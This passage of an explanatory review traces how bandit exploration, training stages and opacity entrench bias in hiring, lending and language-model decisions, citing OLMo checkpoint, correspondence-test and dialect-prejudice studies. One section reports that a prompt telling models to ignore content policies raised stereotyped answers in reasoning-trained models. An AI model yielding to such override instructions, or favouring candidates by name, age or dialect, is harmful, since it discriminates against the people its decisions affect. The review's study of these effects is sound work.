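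Exploration also depends on getting honest evidence from each trial. An interviewer who prefers people with a similar background does not provide it, and the people hired today may be interviewing next year. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model this situation. Each time the firm hires from a group, it sees a result whose average is

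perceived merit = true merit × f(the group's share of all hires so far)

The function f never falls as the share rises, so a group looks better when the firm already employs more of its members. In the simplest case, f equals the share.

Suppose group 1 has a true merit of 0.4 and group 2 has 0.6, but the firm has already hired 100 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2. Group 1's perceived merit is 0.4 × 100/110, or about 0.36, and group 2's is 0.6 × 10/110, or about 0.05. Group 2's perceived merit is about one-seventh of group 1's, even though its true merit is higher.

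An upper-confidence-bound rule would occasionally try group 2 because of its uncertainty bonus. But each trial returns about 0.05 on average, so more trials only make the firm more certain of a wrong estimate and shrink the bonus. Every hire from group 1 also raises that group's share and pushes its perceived merit towards 0.4. Group 2 would look better only after its share of all hires passed 40 per cent, which would take 57 consecutive hires from that group.

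Faw and colleagues prove that the upper-confidence-bound rule can lose merit at a constant rate for as long as it runs. They also simulated 20,000 hires with this rule and two other standard algorithms. When the worse group started with a large majority, all three hired mostly from it more often than not. They sometimes did so even when the better group had the head start.

Knowing the exact bias helps only to a degree, because correcting for it amplifies random noise. The firm could divide each result by the group's share to recover the true merit. With a share of 10/110, that means multiplying each result by 11, which multiplies the variance of the noise by 121.

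In the model, hiring from each group in turn, whatever the early results, corrects the bias. Equal hiring gradually outweighs the unequal start. After 170 more hires from each group, group 1 makes up 60 per cent of the total and both groups have a perceived merit of 0.24. After 1,000 more from each, perceived merit is 0.21 for group 1 and 0.29 for group 2, so the better group is clearly ahead.

The algorithm that Faw and colleagues analyse works in rounds, and drops a group at the end of a round only if its average result trails the best by more than a set margin. The margin starts at 1/2 and halves each round, while each round is about four times as long as the last. At the start of the example the perceived gap is 0.31, which is too small to eliminate group 2 in the first round. By the time the margin is narrow, the groups' shares are nearly equal.

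With two groups and a million planned hires, the published schedule would take nearly 400,000 hires from each group before dropping the worse one. Researchers usually choose such schedules so that a proof holds, and a shorter one might be enough in practice. The proof also requires that the firm know the total number of hires in advance and that the starting counts be small compared with the logarithm of that number. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover a starting count of 100, even though the arithmetic above still favours group 2.

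A more serious limit is that the model applies the same f to every group, so at equal shares all groups face the same discount and are ranked correctly. If evaluators also halved the merit of anyone in group 2, regardless of how many of its members work there, then at equal shares group 1's merit would appear to be 0.2 and group 2's 0.15. The algorithm would eventually eliminate group 2, even though it is the better group. Taking turns corrects only the bias that depends on a group's share of the workforce.

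The model's definition of success would also be troubling if the groups were races or sexes, because once the algorithm has found the group with the highest average, it hires nobody else. Faw and colleagues describe a group as people who share traits relevant to the job, such as a set of skills.

### A hiring game with four equal groups

Too little exploration can create differences even between groups that have no history. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) traced human stereotypes to this cause in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. In a 2025 follow-up, the same psychologists had people play a hiring game. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) then gave the game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*.

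The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up and one person from each group applies. The player chooses one applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded and gets a point if so. The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Players do not know that every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success at every job.

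Players tended to repeat whatever had worked. If a Tufa did well as a doctor, they often gave the next similar job to a Tufa too. Afterwards, they rated some groups as more competent or trustworthy than others.

Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group became in particular types of job. Their index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group works in only one. Random choices score 0.25 rather than 0, because 40 choices rarely come out perfectly even. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading language models of the time averaged 1.39. A group would score about 1.39 if 85 per cent of its hires were in one type of job and the rest in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors.

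These biases are new ones that formed within a single game, not historical ones that training strengthened. The groups were invented, the models' settings did not change during play, and a group that got the doctors' jobs in one run could get the janitors' jobs in the next. The experiment still suggests that a language model making repeated decisions may not explore much on its own.

Stratifying also didn't lower the models' expected scores, because every choice had the same chance of success. A model that sent every Tufa to the hospital would earn as many points on average as one that spread the groups evenly. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10 per cent, early choices usually failed and most models spread the jobs more widely.

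Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which exploring could improve results. Each group was best at one type of job, with a 90 per cent success rate, and had rates of 85, 80 and 75 per cent at the others. After 40 rounds, two models correctly named the best group for a type of job 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to early impressions. But a player who explored evenly would have tried each group only two or three times in each type of job, too few to distinguish 90 per cent from 85. The result shows that the models did not learn the differences, but it is weak evidence about whether better exploration would have helped.

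Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues told the models that the mayor would pay an extra bonus for variety:

bonus = 1 / (1 + number of people from that group already hired for that type of job)

The first Tufa hired for a doctor-type job adds one bonus point, the second adds half a point, and the third adds a third of a point. Over ten jobs of one type, always choosing the same group earns 2.9 bonus points, while spreading the jobs as evenly as possible earns 6.7. With this bonus, nearly every model's hiring became less stratified than random choice, and less stratified than that of human players given the same goal. Google's Gemini was an exception. Asking the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, worked less well.

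The formula resembles an upper-confidence-bound bonus because it shrinks with every hire from the same group, but it rewards balance whether or not there is anything left to learn. Wu and colleagues accept that it could reduce successful hires if groups differ, for instance in education. It also works only if someone has decided which groups to count.

Unlike most real applications, the game gives a player almost no information about an applicant except their group. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average, bringing most models close to random choice. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo cut it by only 0.42.

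### When a label discourages trying

Language models learn associations with real group names from text. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much an option's name affects how likely a model is to try it. Each model chose repeatedly among three options that paid 75, 50 and 25. Some versions used meaningless names such as "f4tjo5". Others used names that suggested an order, like "Highest" and "Lowest", or described something good or bad, like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The meaningful names either matched the payoffs or were misleading, with the best name on the worst option.

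The researchers measured the reward each model missed on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless names, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm. When the names gave a misleading order, its score rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo-3.1 scored 1.00 in a task about recommending clothes, which means it never tried any option but the worst.

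Misleading names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which explored about as well as the standard algorithm. But when the task required general knowledge about clothes and climate, misleading names raised its score to 0.56. Austin and colleagues suggest that models may rely on such associations as tasks become more complex. They ran each condition only ten times, so small differences between models mean little, but a rise from 0.16 to 0.90 is unlikely to be due to chance.

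None of the labels named a social group, but if a group's name works the same way as "Arid Desert", a model could carry a historical stereotype into a new task and then avoid the trials that would disprove it. The payoffs in this experiment had no random noise, so trying each option once would have been enough to find the best one.

Warning the models that the names might mislead made them explore slightly more. Adding a direct instruction to explore had a much larger effect and usually reduced the losses from misleading names. But it also tended to increase losses when the names were truthful, because the models spent turns on options that were as bad as they sounded.

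## What training has done to bias in language models

The arguments so far lead to different predictions about language models. If raters' prejudices get into the reward, bias should shift when developers begin training on preferences. If optimisation favours whatever was already common, more training should increase existing imbalances. Rewarding answers that pass automatic checks should have little effect on bias, while rewarding fair answers should reduce it.

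Researchers can't distinguish between these predictions by testing only a finished chatbot, because a bias in it could have come from any stage of training. They need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most companies publish only the finished model or, at best, one earlier version. The exception is the OLMo family, which Karouzos and colleagues used to study diversity. Its developer, the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes more checkpoints as well as the training data, so most of the evidence on bias also comes from OLMo.

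Pre-training teaches an OLMo model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot. In recent versions, post-training consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR).

### Stereotypes in sentence probabilities

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2 and other open models. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as a claim that old people can't learn new tricks and the same claim about young people. The researchers calculated each sentence's probability under the model, adjusted for length, and counted how often the stereotyped sentence was more probable. An unbiased model should score about 50 per cent.

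The smallest OLMo 2 model has one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It scored 46 per cent before any training, 58 per cent after the first 7 per cent of pre-training, and just under 60 per cent at the end. Post-training began from a checkpoint that favoured the stereotype in 1,002 pairs. That number was 991 after SFT, 1,005 after DPO and 1,001 after reinforcement learning. Chance alone could produce differences this small. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random starting settings, and found that the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, or about 20 pairs.

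The total stayed steady during post-training, but the number of gender pairs in which the model favoured the stereotype rose from 199 to 210 out of 320, while the number of race pairs fell from 305 to 286 out of 508. This resembles the audits of reward models, where most models favoured gender stereotypes and many avoided racial ones. But most of each change happened during SFT, which uses no reward model, so raters could have caused that part only indirectly, for instance if the example answers came from chatbots that had already learned from ratings.

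Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly the training text linked the words in each stereotype, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur within 40 words of each other with how often they would by chance, given each word's frequency. A PMI of 1 means they occur together twice as often as chance would produce. The models tended to prefer the stereotypes that the training text supported most strongly. This link appeared after about 2,000 of OLMo's 1.9 million pre-training steps and lasted through post-training.

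To find out whether post-training changed the associations themselves, the researchers examined the internal states of three families of small models. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and added random noise to the model's internal representation of the word "Italy". They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the model's original preference between the sentences returned. States copied from the post-trained model into the base model restored the preference about as well as the base model's own, and the reverse was also true. Post-training therefore seems to leave these associations in place and only adjust their strength. For stereotypes about professions, the preference became 14 per cent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9 per cent weaker in Llama 3.2.

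Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pre-training, but their own experiments show how hard that would be. They compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text and found broadly similar biases in all of them. Leaving out Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on another.

This is strong evidence that post-training preserves stereotyped associations in small models, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because a chatbot may assign a fairly high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still never write it or act on it.

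### Choosing between two applicants

Economists have long used correspondence tests to detect discrimination by employers. They send out applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, often a name, and compare the callback rates. Since nothing else differs, a gap in callbacks measures the effect of the signal. The test does not measure unfairness that came earlier. If a university had wrongly turned away Black applicants, an employer who treated all the university's graduates alike would still pass.

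Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran such a test on ten open models from different developers, with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after post-training. Each prompt described a vacancy and listed two candidates' job titles, degrees, universities, graduation years and skills, and the model chose one candidate to interview. The researchers varied one candidate's name to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They repeated each version 20 times, swapping the order of the candidates halfway through. If a model chose an engineer 11 times out of 20 with a recent graduation year and 9 times out of 20 with an older one, the callback gap would be 10 percentage points.

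On average, the base models were 2.1 points less likely to choose an older candidate. Post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points. The gap grew in eight of the ten models, most in IBM's Granite 4, where it went from zero to 10 points. It shrank by less than two points in the other two.

Part of this increase may come from models learning to do the task at all. The base version of Granite 4 gave almost no weight to qualifications, and a model that chooses nearly at random cannot discriminate much by age. But this cannot explain the whole increase, because the base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, already gave qualifications considerable weight, and the model's age gap still grew from about 6 to 13 points.

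It is also unclear what the models inferred from the graduation year. A 55-year-old with the same job title as a 25-year-old may look like someone whose career has stalled. The gap could therefore reflect both a stereotype about age and a guess about ability, though an applicant would lose the interview in either case.

For OLMo 3, Bone and colleagues could also test the intermediate training stages. The age gap rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 after SFT, then fell slightly to 9.4 after DPO and 9.3 after reinforcement learning. Bone and colleagues warn against reading too much into a single model, but this result does not support the idea that reinforcement learning caused the age penalty.

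After post-training, the average model slightly favoured Black candidates, by about one point, and female candidates, by about three. By contrast, large American employers in a 2022 field experiment were about two points less likely to call back Black applicants.

There is only limited evidence here of overcorrection, which critics of post-training sometimes see in such results. Overcorrection means that training pushes a gap past equality until it favours the group that used to lose. Nearly all of the average change on race came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions were about seven points less likely to choose Black candidates, and post-training brought the gaps to −0.2 and +1.0 points, close to parity. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 had the largest preference for women, at 9.8 points, but its base version already favoured women by 3.3, so post-training widened an existing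 gap in their favour.

### Rejected by nine models out of ten

A small bias could matter more if every employer used a model that shared it. Someone turned down by one prejudiced manager can try another firm, but similar models may all reject the same person. Bone and colleagues call an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose them less than half the time.

If the models decided independently, and each was equally likely to prefer either candidate, this would happen to about 1 per cent of applicants. If they all agreed, it would happen to about 50 per cent. The actual figure was 5.6 per cent for the base models and 17.3 per cent after post-training.

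Most of this rise was unrelated to demographic groups. Post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications, so they chose the same candidate more often. The correlation between two models' choices, averaged over all versions of a candidate, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

Systemic exclusion still fell unequally across groups. It affected 20.1 per cent of candidates with an earlier graduation year, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger candidates. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent for base models and from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent after post-training. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from nearly three to less than two.

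These rates do not predict how many people would be shut out of work, because each applicant in the experiment faced the same rival for the same vacancy with all ten models. A real job seeker meets different rivals at each firm and may be the stronger candidate at some. The rates also depend heavily on the format. When models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1 per cent in every group for base models and between 47 and 55 per cent after post-training. In both formats, post-training made the models agree more, and older applicants had higher exclusion rates.

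### One small model behind a large average

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chatbots with models trained to reason at length before answering, and its findings seem to contradict the OLMo results. In one test, a user states a prejudice, such as that rich people are smelly, and the model has to agree or disagree. Ordinary chatbots gave a stereotyped response 4.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.4 per cent for models trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

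Only three models make up the GRPO average. The table shows their results together with those of related models.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Stereotyped responses, ordinary prompt | Stereotyped responses when told to ignore content policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Ordinary chatbot | 16% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitating a stronger model | 39% | 25% |
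| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Ordinary chatbot | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GRPO | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Ordinary chatbot | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitating a stronger model | 0% | 4% |
| DeepCoder-14B | GRPO | 0.2% | 6% |

With the ordinary prompt, the whole increase comes from DeepScaleR. The other two GRPO models hardly differ from the chatbots that Kini and colleagues matched them with.

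Even DeepScaleR is weak evidence that reinforcement learning increases bias. Its developers started from the DeepSeek model in the second row, not the ordinary Qwen chatbot in the first. The DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a stronger model's answers and already gave stereotyped responses 39 per cent of the time. Compared with that model, GRPO added about four points with the ordinary prompt and removed about two with the other one. Imitation is a much more likely cause of the jump from the Qwen chatbot's 16 per cent.

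In the last column, the prompt told models to ignore content policies and prefer rude language. All three GRPO models gave more stereotyped responses than their matched chatbots, and so did the models trained only to imitate a stronger model. These results better support a more general worry, that training a model to reason may weaken its resistance to such instructions, whichever method developers use.

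The reward may matter more than the algorithm. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai used the same method to reward less biased answers, and bias fell. Developers trained DeepScaleR on mathematics and DeepCoder on programming, with rewards that did not measure stereotyping.

### More women, same occupations

A model also shows bias in how it fills in details that a prompt leaves out. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the person's job and whether they had been to university, and left the rest, including gender, to the model. A second model then identified the person's gender from the 9,600 stories.

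The odds that the person was a woman rose at every stage of training. They were 2.31 times the base model's odds after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came with SFT. The last increase is too small to distinguish from chance, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 1.65 to 4.65 after DPO and from 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning.

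The comparison with the base model is also less reliable than the later comparisons. Base models continue text and don't consistently follow instructions, so the researchers had to reword the prompt for OLMo's base model and include the opening of the story. Some of the jump at SFT may come from this change in prompt.

Occupation still mattered far more than the stage of training. The odds of being a woman were more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters. Suppose a base model portrays 25 per cent of engineers and 90 per cent of nurses as women. If post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14 for both, the shares become 51 and 97 per cent. The almost even split among engineers looks like a correction, but nurses have become even more uniformly female. The gap between the two jobs has shrunk from 65 to 46 percentage points, while the ratio of their odds has not changed.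 Gadhia and colleagues' statistical model assumes the same multiplier for every occupation, so the three odds ratios cannot show whether some stereotypes weakened more than others.

Whether this is overcorrection depends on what the model is compared with. OLMo 3 gave most occupations a larger share of women than they have in the American workforce, except the most male-dominated ones. The base model already exceeded the workforce share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, and post-training widened the difference. The researchers use the workforce figures as a reference point and do not argue that a model should match them.

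The researchers looked for a cause in the example answers used for SFT. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, but when an answer mentioned someone's occupation, that person was usually a man. Neither pattern explains why the odds more than doubled.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the first OLMo model's pre-training text for 220 occupations and found that only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were slightly rarer still in the base model's own writing. SFT and DPO then increased women's share, although the jobs the model gave to women remained stereotypical. The model had no reinforcement learning stage, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the improvement.

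The two base models leaned in opposite directions, perhaps because the prompts were so different. Thaler and colleagues had the model continue phrases about a worker's typical day. Gadhia and colleagues' prompt mentioned gender and ethnicity as details to fill in, which may have made the model more likely to describe someone other than a White man.

Gadhia and colleagues also found that when the prompt did state the person's gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied than its stories about men, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. After SFT, the stories about women were less varied than those about men by about half a standard deviation, and the gap stayed about that size after DPO and reinforcement learning. Counting the women in the stories would not reveal this disparity.

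### Why the results differ

The OLMo measurements fit together better than the studies' headlines suggest.

| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the model favours the stereotype, all types (Yahia and colleagues) | 59.7% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| The same, gender only | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| The same, race only | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
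| Callback gap for older candidates (Bone and colleagues) | −5.1 points | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Callback gap for Black candidates | +2.0 points | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Odds of assuming a woman, relative to the base model (Gadhia and colleagues) | 1 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 3.14 |

Reinforcement learning had little effect on any measure. Where post-training clearly changed bias, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Post-training amplified age bias and corrected racial bias in the hiring test, where a small advantage for Black candidates disappeared. It corrected bias in the assumed gender of workers in some occupations and amplified it in others.

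Reinforcement learning had a small effect, as the theory predicts when rewards come from automatic checks. This result is weak evidence about rewards that come from people. OLMo's DPO stage is a closer test because it trains on preferences, and the formula for preference training allows it to amplify a leaning greatly. The table shows no such jump. One likely reason is that few of the training pairs compare, say, a male nurse with a female one, so the preferences seldom reward a stereotype directly. The preferences also need not come from people. Thaler and colleagues report that those for the first OLMo model were distilled from another model.

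The tests also measure different behaviour. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to a sentence, Kini and colleagues whether it openly agrees with a prejudice, and Bone and colleagues what it does when a year or a name is the only clue to a person's group. A chatbot can learn to reject an insult about old people without learning to ignore a graduation year. None of these tests covers prejudice against dialects or checks whether a name's influence appears in a model's written reasoning.

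Even a familiar bias test can fail at some stages. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, and got scores near zero, which would normally mean no bias. But their smaller models strongly preferred certain answer letters. Because the stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, that preference could keep the score near zero even when the sentence tests detected bias.

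Developers have worked for years to stop chatbots from insulting people because of race or sex, and public tests concentrate on both, but the most consistent harmful shift in the hiring experiment concerned age. That disparity may not be historical bias, strictly speaking, because nobody has traced it to past discrimination in the example answers.

None of the studies measured whether a bias became harder to remove, which is part of what entrenchment means. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with restored internal states, where the old associations remained usable after post-training. An association that survives one kind of training might still weaken under another that targets it, as the results of *BiasGRPO* suggest.

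### From small open models to the largest systems

The largest model in these studies has 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial systems are thought to have. The finding that models acquire stereotypes early in pre-training probably carries over best to those systems, because every large language model starts by learning which words go together. Yahia and colleagues saw stereotypes rise early in two model families and at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

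The effects of post-training are less likely to carry over to larger models, because they depend on the examples and rewards that each developer chooses. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, ten models of similar size ended up with age gaps of about 1 to 13 points. The gap in a larger model from one of these developers could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

A model's size also affects what a bias test can detect. With the ordinary prompt in Kini and colleagues' study, the Qwen2.5 chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters gave stereotyped responses 16 per cent of the time, and the one with 14 billion never did. A larger model would probably also score zero, whether or not its last round of training had changed it. A score of zero does not guarantee fair decisions, however. The age penalty appeared in models with 14 billion parameters or more, and in Wu and colleagues' hiring game, newer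 and larger models generally formed stronger biases than their predecessors.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compares a model just before and just after reinforcement learning on human ratings, which commercial developers have used to train chatbots since InstructGPT. Some companies test their finished products. According to Kini and colleagues, the published reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5 and o1 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all cover stereotyping. Outsiders can also run a correspondence test on such systems, but they would need the company's earlier checkpoints to find out whether reinforcement learning had made the result better or worse.

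## The case that opacity lets entrenched bias persist

A developer who knows a system is biased can change its reward, retrain it or make it explore. Critics argue that opacity often keeps anyone from finding out about the bias. They also argue that feedback loops and opacity make each other worse, because a system's decisions limit the evidence about its mistakes, and without that evidence nobody corrects the decisions.

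### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 700 in each group would repay. A lender approves 600 applicants from group A but only 200 from group B. In both groups, 90 per cent of the approved applicants repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Visible to an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Approved and repaid | 540 of 600 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | Yes |
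| Rejected but would have repaid | 160 of 400 (40%) | 520 of 800 (65%) | No |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 160 of 700 (23%) | 520 of 700 (74%) | No |

An audit of the approved loans finds no difference between the groups. The auditor can see the gap in approval rates, but the lender can answer that people in B are less likely to repay, and nothing in its records contradicts this. The records don't show whether the 800 rejected applicants from B would have repaid. If all of them would have defaulted, the lender refused no creditworthy applicants from B. If all would have repaid, it refused 82 per cent of B's creditworthy applicants. For A, the possible range is 0 to 43 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the auditor cannot tell which group had the higher rate of mistaken refusals.

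Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is the same gap in evidence as selective feedback, but it affects an auditor instead of a learning system. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied it in 2017, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that measures of disparity that depend on people's true outcomes, such as the one in the last row of the table, require further assumptions.

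*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two such assumptions. The first is that among applicants with the same recorded details, those the lender rejected would have repaid as often as those it approved. This can fail when a person makes the decision. A judge, for example, may notice something in court that nobody writes down, so defendants who go free may differ from those with identical files who stay in jail. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. An automated lender that uses only recorded details satisfies the first assumption, but a strict cut-off violates the second because nobody below it gets a loan.

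*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the records include everything relevant. Reweighting the approved loans, for example, does not help if no borrower resembles the rejected applicants. An auditor can instead use the approved loans to predict how the rejected applicants would have done, but must trust the prediction for people unlike anyone who got a loan.

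A lender can get better evidence by exploring. If it approved 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, about 40 from A and 65 from B would repay, a difference too large to put down to chance. Without exploration, the evidence can shrink each year. If the lender retrains its model on its own loans and then approves only 50 people from B, the margin of error on their repayment rate doubles from about 4 to 8 percentage points.

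Missing outcomes may also lead developers to train models on past decisions instead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff learn what happened only in the cases they investigate. In simulations, every model that learned from outcomes became less accurate when some outcomes were missing. A model that imitated the staff was unaffected, because the hotline had a record of every decision. A developer who chose the imitating model for this reason would also copy any bias in the staff's decisions. A method that combined decisions with outcomes did best in all but one of the situations tested.

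### Scores without reasons and policies that change

An auditor with full access to a company's training records may still not find the cause of a bias. If a reference letter that calls a female engineer warm and caring gets a high reward score, the auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether that description or the quality of the writing raised it.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes ordinary reward scores as opaque and proposes a reward model whose scores developers can trace to separate features of an answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests which feature of an answer might explain an existing reward model's score, then adds or removes that feature to see whether the score rises or falls. Such methods can partly explain a score, but they do not reveal which raters or comparisons led the model to reward the feature.

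Findings about one reward model may not apply to another. Christian found that ten open models scored the same words very differently, even when trained for similar purposes. The models also tended to overvalue common words.

A company may also replace or retrain the system after the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well an audit's results held up after a year. The audit, run in September 2025, asked four language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, using the same pitch but varying the founder's name and university. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

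The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it the same prompts and found a significantly different pattern of bias. The model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The cause is unknown, and the first audit did not record which version of the model had answered.

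The direction of this preference was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in every run Facchini made, including those on the retired models' successors. An old audit could therefore still indicate a bias after its numbers had gone out of date. But New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while none of the providers Facchini examined promised 12 months' notice of a change, and some promised no notice at all.

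None of these models was learning from its investments, so any changes came from the provider. A policy that keeps learning can change without anyone deciding to change it. Researchers have not measured how quickly an audit of such a policy becomes outdated.

Repeating the audit after each update creates a statistical problem. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that test the original and updated models on the same new cases. In one example, the original model approves 50 per cent of qualified people in both groups. The updated model approves 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other, so the update has created a gap of 5 percentage points.

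The auditor sees only a sample of 2,000 people from one group and 500 from the other, so the original model's two approval rates will differ slightly by chance. If the auditor records the size of the gap but not its direction, these chance differences can't cancel out. On average, the original model appears to have a gap of about 2 points, so the update seems to have added only 3. Averaging ten such audits makes this estimate look more precise but leaves it at 3 points.

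Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits under messier conditions. One common way of calculating the margin of error gave a definite verdict in only 81 audits, and three of those were wrong. Another gave 419, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 false findings that disparity had fallen. In these simulations the auditor knew the true outcome for everyone in the sample. Ceross and Zhu note that auditors need further assumptions when a model's decisions affect which outcomes are later observed, as in the lending example.

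Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor examine possible updates in advance. The owner specifies a set of models from which the next version will come, and the auditor looks for those with the same gap in approval rates as the current model. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite set but not for every infinite one. A company whose policy keeps learning would also have to keep it within the approved versions.

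### Prejudice against a dialect

Training can remove the signs of prejudice that people look for without removing its effect on decisions. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted a linguistics technique in which listeners judge speakers after hearing speech in two dialects. They gave tweets in African American Language and in standard English to 12 language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

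One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American Language with translations that had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". A second set used tweets that did not match in meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

The models linked African American Language with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that people reported in any survey in a series going back to 1933. When the prompt asked directly about African Americans, most of the models produced more positive associations than people did in any of the surveys.

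The dialect also changed the models' decisions. The models matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted the defendant 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American Language and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for African American Language and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, but dialect alone was enough to affect the models' verdicts.

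Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American Language | −1.15 | −1.03 |

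The first change was statistically significant and the second was not. Human feedback seems to have corrected the open stereotype and preserved the hidden one. Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that it widened the gap between the two, but the gap grew because the open stereotype improved. The hidden one did not clearly get worse. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and GPT-3.5's training differed from GPT-3's in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the usual collections of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

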